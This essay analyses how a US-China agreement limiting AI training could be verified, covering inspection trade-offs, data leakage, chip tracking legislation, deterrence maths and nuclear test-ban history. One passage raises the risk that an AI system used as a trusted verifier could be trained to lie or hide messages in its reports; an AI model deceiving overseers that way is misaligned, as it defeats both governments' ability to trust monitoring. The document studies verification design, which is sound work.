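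Integration is harder to judge because it differs between the two countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites and have no role in national security. The United States comes closer to this than China, though some American data centres also do government work. An agreement could exempt military sites, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran largely did. That deal provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Exempting military data centres would be riskier, because a state could carry out an entire forbidden training run inside one.

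Vaynman and Volpe suggest addressing this trade-off for AI by regulating what states do with the technology instead of what they possess. This requires less access, but a state can respond only after the harm has occurred. Researchers who fear the creation of a dangerous model would consider that too late.

### How better analysis can make a deal harder

Coe and Vaynman expect better satellites and other national technical means to make more agreements possible, because states would need fewer inspections. Daley accepts this but points out that software able to find a hidden training run in a set of data can also find other things in it.

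Daley considers a fairly modest agreement, in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let monitors follow it. A joint technical body would receive records of chip use. Even simple totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps in them could show how reliable a country's computing supply is. A rival could combine these totals with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store the records and analyse them again years later with better AI, so a state deciding what to disclose has to guess what future systems could infer.

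Records that are harmless individually can reveal secrets when combined. Suppose a data centre reports its compute use each hour, to the nearest percentage point. Each report contains less than seven bits of information, and a year of them comes to about seven kilobytes. That is far too little to hold a model's weights, but enough to show when each large training run began, paused and finished.

Fear of such inferences can set off a cycle. The inspected state releases less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. The rival then analyses the remaining data more cleverly and asks for further access, which makes the inspected state even more cautious. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement less likely.

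In the earlier model, better analysis lets the observer achieve 33% detection with less access, but it also lowers the level of access at which the observer learns too much. Whether a deal becomes easier depends on which change is larger, and nobody has measured either for AI data centres. Designers should therefore test for the possibility Daley warns about, but there is no particular reason to think it is the usual result.

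Daley's main recommendation, which he calls "filterability", is that evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else a monitor might learn, and that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see would not be enough. A filter on official reports would not limit what a rival learns from its own spies and satellites.

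### Revealing the answer and little else

The sensor that American negotiators devised for the missile plant was a filter of this kind. It checked one narrow fact about a physical object, which helped two hostile governments accept it. AI researchers are trying to build similar filters for computation, using zero-knowledge proofs, sealed computers and other methods that leak less information than an ordinary inspection.

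Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that shows how to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. This improves on a promise of discretion, because two governments could test a measured leak and negotiate over it. But the work doesn't show that leaks would stay small across a whole monitoring regime, with many sites, years of repeated questions and a hostile state combining the answers with its other intelligence. Daley says that filterability for frontier computing against such an opponent remains a conjecture.

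Repeated questions can expose a secret even when each answer is only yes or no. If a verifier can choose any amount of computing power and ask whether a run used less, it can halve the range of possible totals with each question. Ten answers would narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size. An agreement could prevent this by fixing the question in advance, so that the verifier learns only whether the run was below the agreed threshold.

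Fixed questions work less well for complicated rules. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a more flexible system in which an AI agent audits private data on the verifier's behalf. The verifier's own agent sends a question, receives a verdict and uses it to choose the next question. The auditing agent and the data's owner both sign a running record, which makes it hard for either to change its account later. At the end, the verifier gets a short certificate and an encrypted copy of the full log, which it can't read unless the owner supplies a secret.

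This system would give the inspected state much of the evidence Daley wants about how a monitor handled its data, but both rivals would have to trust a chip's security features. A skilled verifier could also learn more than it needs by basing each question on the last answer, so an agreement would have to limit the number and kind of questions.

Some claims may be hard to check privately because they involve more than calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that wants evidence that an AI-designed drug works before it invests. Getting that evidence requires a laboratory test. According to the paper, earlier research had found limits on how efficiently anyone can verify computations that rely on such outside information, even when privacy doesn't matter. A training run's total compute can be calculated, so it should suit cryptographic proof fairly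 well, but deciding whether an experiment is forbidden research or a model is dangerous may require judgement that a proof can't provide.

Peigné and colleagues argue that states will have the option of an agreement only if a method for verifying training exists before negotiations begin. They want the method to prove how much compute a run used, what kind of training it was and whether the developer filtered the data as promised, while keeping everything else private. Such a method would verify most of what a training cap requires, but only for runs that the state submits.

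A more ambitious idea is to let an AI system that both sides trust examine everything and report only its conclusion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that this could verify complex properties without revealing the underlying data, but says the approach would need favourable developments in AI. Each government would have to be confident that the other had not trained the system to lie or to hide messages in its reports.

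## Why governments and companies withhold chip and production data

Anyone designing a filter for inspections has to know which secrets to protect, and these differ between the United States and China. American companies tell investors a good deal about the chips they buy but little about how they train models. Chinese developers have published many of their training methods, but nobody outside China has a reliable count of the chips the country makes or owns. If an agreement required the same records from both governments, one would usually give up more secret information than the other.

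### Who holds the data and what is already public

| Data | Who holds it | What a rival could do with it | What is already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory output and yields | Chip factories and their equipment suppliers | Work out which export controls hurt most | Company revenue and total wafer shipments |
| Chip stocks | Cloud companies, AI developers, chip sellers | Estimate the largest possible training run, trace smuggled chips | Fairly good figures for large American firms, rough estimates for China |
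| Locations | Data-centre owners, power companies, local officials | Plan sabotage or an attack | Many of the largest sites |
| Workloads | Data-centre operators and their customers | Follow a competitor's projects | Very little |
| Training methods | AI developers | Copy them | Many Chinese methods, few from the leading American developers |

Yield is the share of processors on a wafer that work. Outsiders can roughly estimate how many wafers a factory processes from the machines it has bought, but companies usually keep the yield secret. Suppose a factory starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large processors. At a yield of 30% it makes 180,000 working processors a month, and at 60% it makes 360,000. A rival that learned the yield would know roughly how many working processors the factory makes. If it also learned where in the process the chips failed, it would have a good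 idea of which machines were limiting the factory's output.

Public figures for how many AI chips China has are much rougher than those for the United States. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* used data from the research firm SemiAnalysis to project that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, including 1.9 million made by Huawei. The projection left out smuggled chips because CSIS had no good way to count them. Including Epoch AI's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would raise the total by about 10%.

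Developers rarely say what their chips have been doing, but there are exceptions. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives enough detail for anyone to calculate the compute. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run used roughly

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

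DeepSeek also says that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Both figures can be right only if the chips ran at about a third of their rated 16-bit speed, which is plausible. So a company can disclose a run's total compute and stay in business. But DeepSeek notes that its figures exclude earlier research and experiments, so they don't show what else its chips did.

### What China might lose by disclosing

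The claim that China hides its output to blunt export controls is an inference. CSIS reasons from the position of an imagined Chinese planner and cites no Chinese document that states the policy. The planner would obscure factory capacity and yields so that Washington couldn't judge how well its controls were working, and would hide successes until they were secure to avoid provoking new restrictions. CSIS suggests that the United States might not learn of a major Chinese advance until one or two years later.

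The inference is plausible because American officials could use the data immediately. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Detailed yields would help its supporters choose which machines to restrict. Beijing may also think that no output figure is safe to publish, because Washington could take a low one as evidence that its controls are working and should stay, and a high one as a reason to tighten them. Still, Chinese companies do advertise some strengths. In September 2025, Huawei announced its plans for new AI chips through 2028.

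Stock data could also expose smuggled chips and the routes they took. Serial numbers would do this better than totals, because the manufacturer can match each one to the first buyer, and investigators could then ask that buyer where the chip went. An honest Chinese declaration of serial numbers would therefore give American prosecutors several hundred thousand leads. Chinese officials are unlikely to state this reason publicly, so outsiders have to infer it from what the records would show.

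An agreement might offer an amnesty for chips already smuggled into China. That would protect the companies that declared the chips, but Washington would still learn the smuggling routes and could close them. Beijing would lose less by disclosing old chips than recent arrivals, so the problem should shrink over time if smuggling stopped when the agreement began.

Fear of sabotage is better documented. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in advanced chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents, but its announcement included no technical evidence.

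Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips contained no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building in a kill switch would help hackers.

The summons shows that Chinese officials made the complaint, but they may not have believed it. They also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare about Nvidia served that purpose. Still, the complaint fits a wider pattern of suspicion of foreign technology. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) reports that a Chinese vulnerability database later identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The United States has restricted imports of Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected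 power equipment because of similar fears.

The fear in the Nvidia case, which was about functions inside a chip, could easily extend to a list of data-centre addresses. The MIRI draft treaty allows states to disrupt an offender's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes states deterring one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects, at first with cyberattacks and possibly with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks also directs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for American chips to report their location. A Chinese official who had read these proposals could reasonably worry about who might obtain the location data.

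Chinese law also limits what companies can share. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and doesn't cover people abroad who use a model through a website or app. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

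The draft concerns trade, and neither account of it mentions treaty inspections. But if technical descriptions of a cluster counted as controlled technology, a Chinese company might need a licence before showing them to a foreign inspector. This wouldn't prevent an agreement that Beijing wanted, since the government could grant the licence, but it would let officials block individual disclosures once the agreement was in place.

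### American secrets

Some American AI work is classified. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that since April 2024 the government's nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether they could help someone acquire nuclear or radiological weapons. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a model. The benchmark's thresholds are also secret because they could reveal something about American cyber operations, but a treaty would need thresholds that China could see.

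It is less clear how much of this work an inspector would encounter. Classified tests may not share chips with commercial jobs, and agencies have good reason to keep them apart. But if a company moves chips between commercial and government use, a full log would show when the government used them and for how long. Removing the government's hours would leave gaps large enough to hide a forbidden run. This motive for withholding logs is an inference from known facts about the work.

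Theft is a well-documented concern. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into large clusters. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Foreign inspectors might see some of the same technology if they entered a data centre to check how its chips communicate.

The dispute extended to AI models in September 2026, when three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended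 it in July as a standard technique. Xiao writes that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards after Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

Sources disagree about how much China gained from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

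The accusations of distillation help explain why Washington is reluctant to share anything about its models, but they are weak evidence against verification. Distillation requires large numbers of a model's answers, which a company can collect as a paying customer. A chip count or training FLOP total would not help with it. The concern is stronger for checks that rerun a model, because they could leak both its answers and its weights.

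Requests for access can also look like attempts at theft. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system itself. The Asia Society warns that Washington can easily read this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. It adds that American laboratories look like part of the state to Beijing because they work closely with security agencies.

### Companies have their own reasons

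Cloud companies have to protect their customers' secrets as well as their own. Those customers include competing AI developers, and one could learn from a detailed usage record when another had started a large project. Contracts usually require the provider to keep such information confidential. Nvidia discloses in its financial filings how much of its revenue comes from its largest direct customers, but it calls them "Customer A" and "Customer B".

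Companies are also wary of sharing trade secrets with their own governments. China created a National Data Administration in 2023, partly to reduce the amount of data that technology companies kept to themselves. According to the Asia Society, companies reportedly resisted its early attempts to list the data they held. Beijing might therefore need to overcome resistance from its own companies before it could make a full declaration to other states. According to Lawfare, competition among states and among corporations limits what they are willing to reveal.

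A company may also withhold what it knows about whether monitoring is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called proposed rules on chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. If Foster is right, negotiators should be cautious about industry claims of what is technically possible.

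### The Chip Security Act

The rules the association opposed are in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would order the US Commerce Department to require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips after export. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the department to study additional security methods.

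The chip security bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the Supermicro smuggling indictment a week earlier had given it new urgency. The bill has 17 Republican and 13 Democratic backers, according to Legis1. In July congressional leaders prepared to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

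Tim Scott, the last senator whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the package includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

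Supporters argue that tracking would allow more trade, because officials could approve more sales to countries that now look risky if they could check where the chips went. Without tracking, the Center for AI Safety says, American officials must either restrict exports broadly, which encourages buyers to turn to Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. The group also says that signal timing protects privacy and doesn't enable government surveillance. This is a fair description of a timed reply, which reveals roughly where a chip is but nothing about what the chip is doing. It would not be true of every mechanism the bill allows, since an on-site inspector sees much more.

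The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems that depend on them. The risk depends largely on the design. A chip that only signs a reply gives an outsider no way to shut it down, but software that accepts remote commands might. Even a signed reply needs a secret key and extra code, though, and a flaw in that code could affect every chip that uses it.

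Others find the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could bring missing chips back before the inspection. Rehman also criticises the bill for giving the department up to a year to impose the main requirement, compared with 180 days in the original version. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about surprise is sound and applies equally to treaty inspections.

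Nvidia has begun tracking some chips before the law requires it. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where their processors are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites a CSET estimate that such methods can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. The software covers 100,000 processors so far, about 0.5% of the roughly 19 million AI chips that CSIS projected for the United States and China together at the end of 2025. It also raises a confidentiality question for the neoclouds' own customers. Seyfferth's *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (2026) describes the data the software collects and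 what those customers should clarify.

### Why an export-control tracker makes a poor treaty instrument

The same system would be hard to reuse for verifying a treaty, mostly because its purpose is different. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) says American technology should underpin AI worldwide to "advance the foreign policy and national security objectives" of the United States and its allies. The committee version that Rehman quotes focuses on whether a chip has gone to "destinations of concern", which include China. A treaty would have to treat most chips in China as legitimate and require checks on whether Beijing had declared them.

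| | Export-control tracker | Treaty instrument |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | American chips where US law forbids them | Undeclared chips in either country |
| Chips it covers | Exports of covered chips | Every advanced chip in both countries |
| Who receives the results | The chipmaker and the US government | Both governments, or a joint body |
| What follows an alarm | Investigation, prosecution or tighter licensing | An inquiry under rules both sides have agreed |

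The tracker's uneven coverage alone would make it unacceptable to Beijing. It would report on exported chips but not on those in American data centres, which hold much of the world's stock. It would also miss Huawei's chips, and that gap would trouble Washington more each year as Chinese output grew.

Control of the equipment is another problem, because if Nvidia issues the keys and runs the servers, China cannot independently confirm that a chip sends only its location or that the recorded location is correct. Nvidia's other plans are unlikely to reassure Chinese officials. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company is also creating a team for national security and "global intelligence". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new compliance chief will report to Huang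 and the board. These are sensible steps for a company under investigation by Congress, but they tie the software more closely to US government policy.

In July, Beijing objected to the Chip Security Act and its two accompanying bills, as Chow (2026) describes in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Chinese officials had condemned American chip tracking as a security risk in 2025, and then as an attack on trade. If they accepted similar equipment under a treaty, they would have to explain why it was acceptable there.

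The method favours neither side, because no signal travels faster than light, whether the server is American or Chinese. Engineers could reuse the timing technique and what they learn from running it on large numbers of chips, but they would need to replace the servers and the system of keys with ones that both governments could check. *Verification for International AI Governance (2025)*, an Oxford report, proposes starting with purpose-built equipment. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, which both sides had verified, to analyse private data without exposing it.

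### What the two sides could share

Much of the data is less secret than people who argue about it suggest. American companies publish their capital spending, satellites photograph the largest sites, and permits often give the sites' power supply. A state reveals little by declaring a large site that a rival has already photographed. The declaration still helps the verifier, who would otherwise rely on an analyst's guess. Inspectors can check the declaration, and the state would have to answer for it if it were false.

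Some researchers think technical measures could also limit how much states have to reveal. Amodo suggests disclosing a narrow set of checkable claims and withholding weights, customer data and site details. Lawfare proposes private computation, which shows the verifier a result but not the underlying data. These ideas address American worries about models better than Chinese worries about chips. A proof can conceal the weights used in a calculation, but a total chip count is itself sensitive, and cryptography cannot hide a number that has to be reported. China could instead prove that its stock was below an agreed ceiling, although someone would still have to check that the list of chips behind the proof was complete.

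Talks have continued despite the accusations. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two governments were discussing an alert system for AI incidents less than two weeks after the American advisory on distillation. Xiao, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants technical experts to meet regularly, in third countries if necessary. Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have few chances to meet, and should be able to do so without worrying about trouble with later travel or with regulators.

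A few Chinese and Western specialists have worked together on verification. Shih and colleagues published a paper through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. Its 12 authors include the Chinese international-relations scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The paper discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. It is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can discuss the subject publicly and agree on a text. It commits neither government to releasing any data, and Shih and colleagues say that finding acceptable arrangements will require work with public authorities and industry, which hold the records.

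## How distrust undermines a monitoring regime

A government that withholds records to protect its secrets looks, from outside, much like one that is hiding a violation. This is the basis of an argument that monitoring between rivals will fail even if the equipment works:

1. A state that cheats undetected gains an advantage.
2. Each side knows that the other faces this temptation.
3. Each side therefore demands more access.
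4. The other side refuses some of it, because access exposes secrets.
5. The side that was refused interprets the remaining doubt in the worst way, and either demands still more or abandons the agreement.

The second step already appears in American politics. When asked whether the United States might pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes him as an example of the "assurance dilemma", the difficulty of knowing that a rival will keep its word. Coe and Vaynman's model explains the fourth step. All five steps are tendencies, and an agreement could survive if one of them proved weak.

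### When cheating pays

Let d be the probability that monitors detect a violation in time for someone to act, C the cost to the cheater if they do, and G the cheater's gain if they don't. Cheating fails to pay when

dC > (1 − d)G,

or, rearranged, when d > G / (G + C). If getting caught costs 5 units and success brings 10, monitors need a detection rate above 67%. If success brings 100, they need more than 95%.

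| Gain if undetected (G) | Detection needed if C = 5 | If C = 50 | If C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 17% | 9% |
| 100 | 95% | 67% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 91% |

The units are arbitrary, and the condition leaves out the expense of a covert programme and the chance that it fails, which would both make cheating less attractive. The condition still shows why beliefs about AI matter so much to verification. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare in 2025, describe a race whose participants believe that the winner will "rule the world" and that the loser might not survive a war. A government that believes this will set G very high. If the loss from being caught is 5, raising G from 10 to 100 cuts the share of violations that monitors can miss before cheating pays off from one in three to one in 21.

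Two governments could agree on exactly what the sensors can detect but disagree about whether it is enough, because one expects a lead in AI to be decisive and the other expects it to be temporary. Deterrence depends on how much the potential cheater values success, and its rival can only guess at that. Washington might demand 95% detection because it thinks Beijing believes a lead would be decisive, even if Beijing doesn't.

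### Whether a frightened state would cheat

Some supporters of a slowdown reject the first step. Governments would sign a strict agreement only if they were afraid of losing control of AI, they argue, and a government with that fear wouldn't want a secret project of its own. Suppose a powerful AI is worth 100 to a state that controls it, while losing control would cost 1,000. If p is the chance of losing control, the expected gain is

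100(1 − p) − 1,000p,

which is negative once p exceeds about 9%. A state that believed this would have no reason to cheat, whether or not anybody was watching.

But fear affects where states set the limit more than whether they comply with it. States would presumably set it well below the level they considered dangerous. A state could then exceed it moderately and gain an advantage over its rival while adding, say, a 1% risk of losing control. With the numbers above, that violation is worth 89.

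The objection is right about the most reckless violations, which most worry people like the MIRI drafters, but it's less convincing about modest ones. Governments do sometimes keep promises they would benefit from breaking, but the record isn't reassuring. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, concludes from four decades of arms control that some states sign agreements intending to cheat. A rival also can't observe how frightened a government is, and the next leader may be less frightened.

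### What a refusal or an alarm proves

Distrust can lead officials to treat a refused inspection as stronger evidence of cheating than it is. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing is cheating, and Beijing turns inspectors away from a data centre. If cheats refuse 90% of inspections and honest states refuse 5%, Washington's estimate should rise to 82% under Bayes' rule. If honest states refuse 60%, because a visit would expose unrelated secrets, it should rise only to 27%. Officials who assume that an honest state has nothing to hide will settle on the higher estimate when the lower one may be closer to the truth.

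An alarm from monitoring equipment is more likely to be false when the rival is more trustworthy. Suppose monitors detect 70% of real violations in a year and wrongly accuse 5% of honest states. If one rival in five is cheating, then out of 1,000 rivals the monitors raise 140 true alarms and 40 false ones, so 78% of alarms are correct. If only one in 50 is cheating, they raise 14 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only 22% are correct.

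Over a long agreement, false alarms are almost unavoidable. If an honest state has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm each year, it has a 40% chance of facing at least one false accusation within ten years. If two honest states monitor each other, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be falsely accused in that time. The agreement needs a way to investigate an alarm before anyone acts on it.

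Demanding better detection can lead to more false accusations, because the easiest way to catch more violations is to treat fainter signs as suspicious. If monitors detected 95% of violations but had a 20% false-alarm rate, an alarm about the more trustworthy rival would be right only 9% of the time. A government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive would want the extra detection anyway. Catching more violations without making more false accusations would require better instruments or new sources of evidence.

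### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about how much doubt to accept when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs could record underground explosions from far away but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviets proposed three visits a year in August 1960, after the Americans had suggested 20. In November 1961 they withdrew their offer to allow any visits, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies".

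The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes how the argument continued. In 1961 the Soviets insisted on a veto over inspections, much like the one the MIRI draft apparently gives each power. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later showed interest in automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", but President Kennedy replied that two or three would be far too few. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections a year. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, said he had mentioned eight to ten. No interpreter was present at the two informal conversations in question.

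By February 1963, the Americans had come down to seven inspections a year in the nuclear test ban talks, while the Soviets would still consider only two or three. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that April, describes a proposed compromise of a fixed number of inspections, believed to be 30, over seven years. That would have averaged just over four a year and let the inspecting side save visits for suspicious periods. Khrushchev did not take it up. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 15 July he told the American and British negotiators he would allow no inspections.

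Within three weeks the governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspections. It did not ban underground tests, and states carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate. Arithmetic supports this. If inspectors chose at random among 100 suspicious tremors a year, three visits would give them a 3% chance of reaching the site of a particular secret test, and seven visits a 7% chance. How well they could choose which tremors to inspect mattered more. The gap of four visits probably wasn't the main obstacle either, since Khrushchev withdrew even his own offer in the final round of talks.

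The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what inspection was for. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the Americans saw a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, while the Soviets saw control without disarmament as espionage. SIPRI considers both positions sincere. The side with more to hide could raise the Soviet objection against notice-only AI agreements, which permit monitoring without limiting anything.

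### Who decides what is adequate

*The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) follows disputes over verification across 35 years. Daley draws on this history for the argument that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. Technical evidence about the detection limits of instruments and the costs of evasion narrows the range of defensible answers, but politicians choose among those that remain.

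The dispute over hiding nuclear tests in underground caverns shows how distrust can undermine a monitoring regime. Setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity weakens the seismic signal. Opponents of a test ban assumed that geology and engineering would favour a state that cheated, and they treated any remaining possibility of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how difficult evasion would be and what would happen to a state caught attempting it. Both sides had scientific support, but science alone could not settle how much risk of evasion was acceptable.

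Both supporters and opponents of arms control often exaggerated. *Politics of verification* describes supporters who boasted that satellites could read Soviet licence plates, and opponents who compiled long lists of violations and terrifying scenarios. Because most of the relevant information was secret, the public couldn't tell who was right.

In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze offered a more precise standard, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should detect patterns of small violations. This test is sensible for missiles because planners could estimate their effects. Applying it to AI would require agreement on how much hidden compute is militarily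 significant, and nobody knows how much is.

Daley expects a similar contest over any compute threshold. Politicians would have to settle how large a hidden run monitors must be able to find, how reliably and how fast. Some objections would expose real defects, while others would be attempts to block the agreement by making impossible technical demands. Domestic opponents could cite any uncertainty as a reason for more intrusive monitoring. To make this tactic harder, Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance which methods of evasion to test, disclose who pays for the tests, repeat them independently and publish the range of uncertainty. Daley admits that these steps wouldn't help if the parties didn't trust the panel that ran the tests.

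Rivals have nevertheless granted one another extensive access. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) combines the six features in the Alva Myrdal Centre's comparison of 31 agreements into a score out of 100 for the strength of verification. Two agreements between Washington and Moscow, the 1991 START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons and the INF Treaty, score about 59 and 54. The Biological Weapons Convention scores 19, although biological weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average, but the paper attributes the exceptions to this pattern to the politics of each negotiation. It credits the high American-Soviet scores to both sides having equal reason and equal ability to demand rigorous checks.

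The exact scores deserve little weight because they come from a two-day research event and the team chose how much each feature should count. But the INF and START inspections happened, so the fourth step of the argument isn't inevitable.

### Twenty years of joint seismology

Scientists began cooperating on seismic monitoring before the politics improved. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up an expert group on detecting and identifying seismic events, according to a progress report by the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Specialists from rival blocs worked together in the group under a Swedish chairman, Ola Dahlman, and ran their first technical test in 1984. Console notes in *The GSE Story* that countries mainly exchanged summary measurements of seismic signals. Larger trials followed, and the group's work became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive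 Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured underground explosions at each other's test sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this Joint Verification Experiment with helping progress on arms-control agreements. Two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions, signed in 1974 and 1976, came into force in 1990 with new verification rules.

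Rivals can build and test monitoring equipment well before they trust each other enough to use it in a treaty, but the seismic precedent has limits. Daley notes that the expert group worked within an established system of arms-control talks and took two decades, and wants AI tests to run in short cycles that might start with unofficial or parallel national exercises. Seismic data were also easier to share, because a recording of ground movement reveals little about how to build a bomb, while a data centre's logs may reveal a good deal about how to build a model. AI training methods would also change while experts were studying them, unlike the rock in the seismic work.

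Technical success did not resolve the political disagreements either. By the late 1960s, seismology had reached the standard negotiators wanted in 1963, but states did not agree on a full nuclear test ban until 1996. The ban is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have never ratified it.

### After detection

The risk of detection deters a state from violating an agreement only if it expects harmful consequences. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and again in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1961). A state has little reason to fear discovery if it expects to discourage, evade or absorb the response.

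According to Roberts, Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures return the injured state to where it would have been without the agreement. Under a cap on training, this might mean resuming its own large runs. Iklé thought such measures would deter poorly and summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". They make C zero in the deterrence condition, so a state can expect to gain from cheating at any detection rate below 100%. Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied, but the injured state has to pay for extra weapons and risk a faster arms race.

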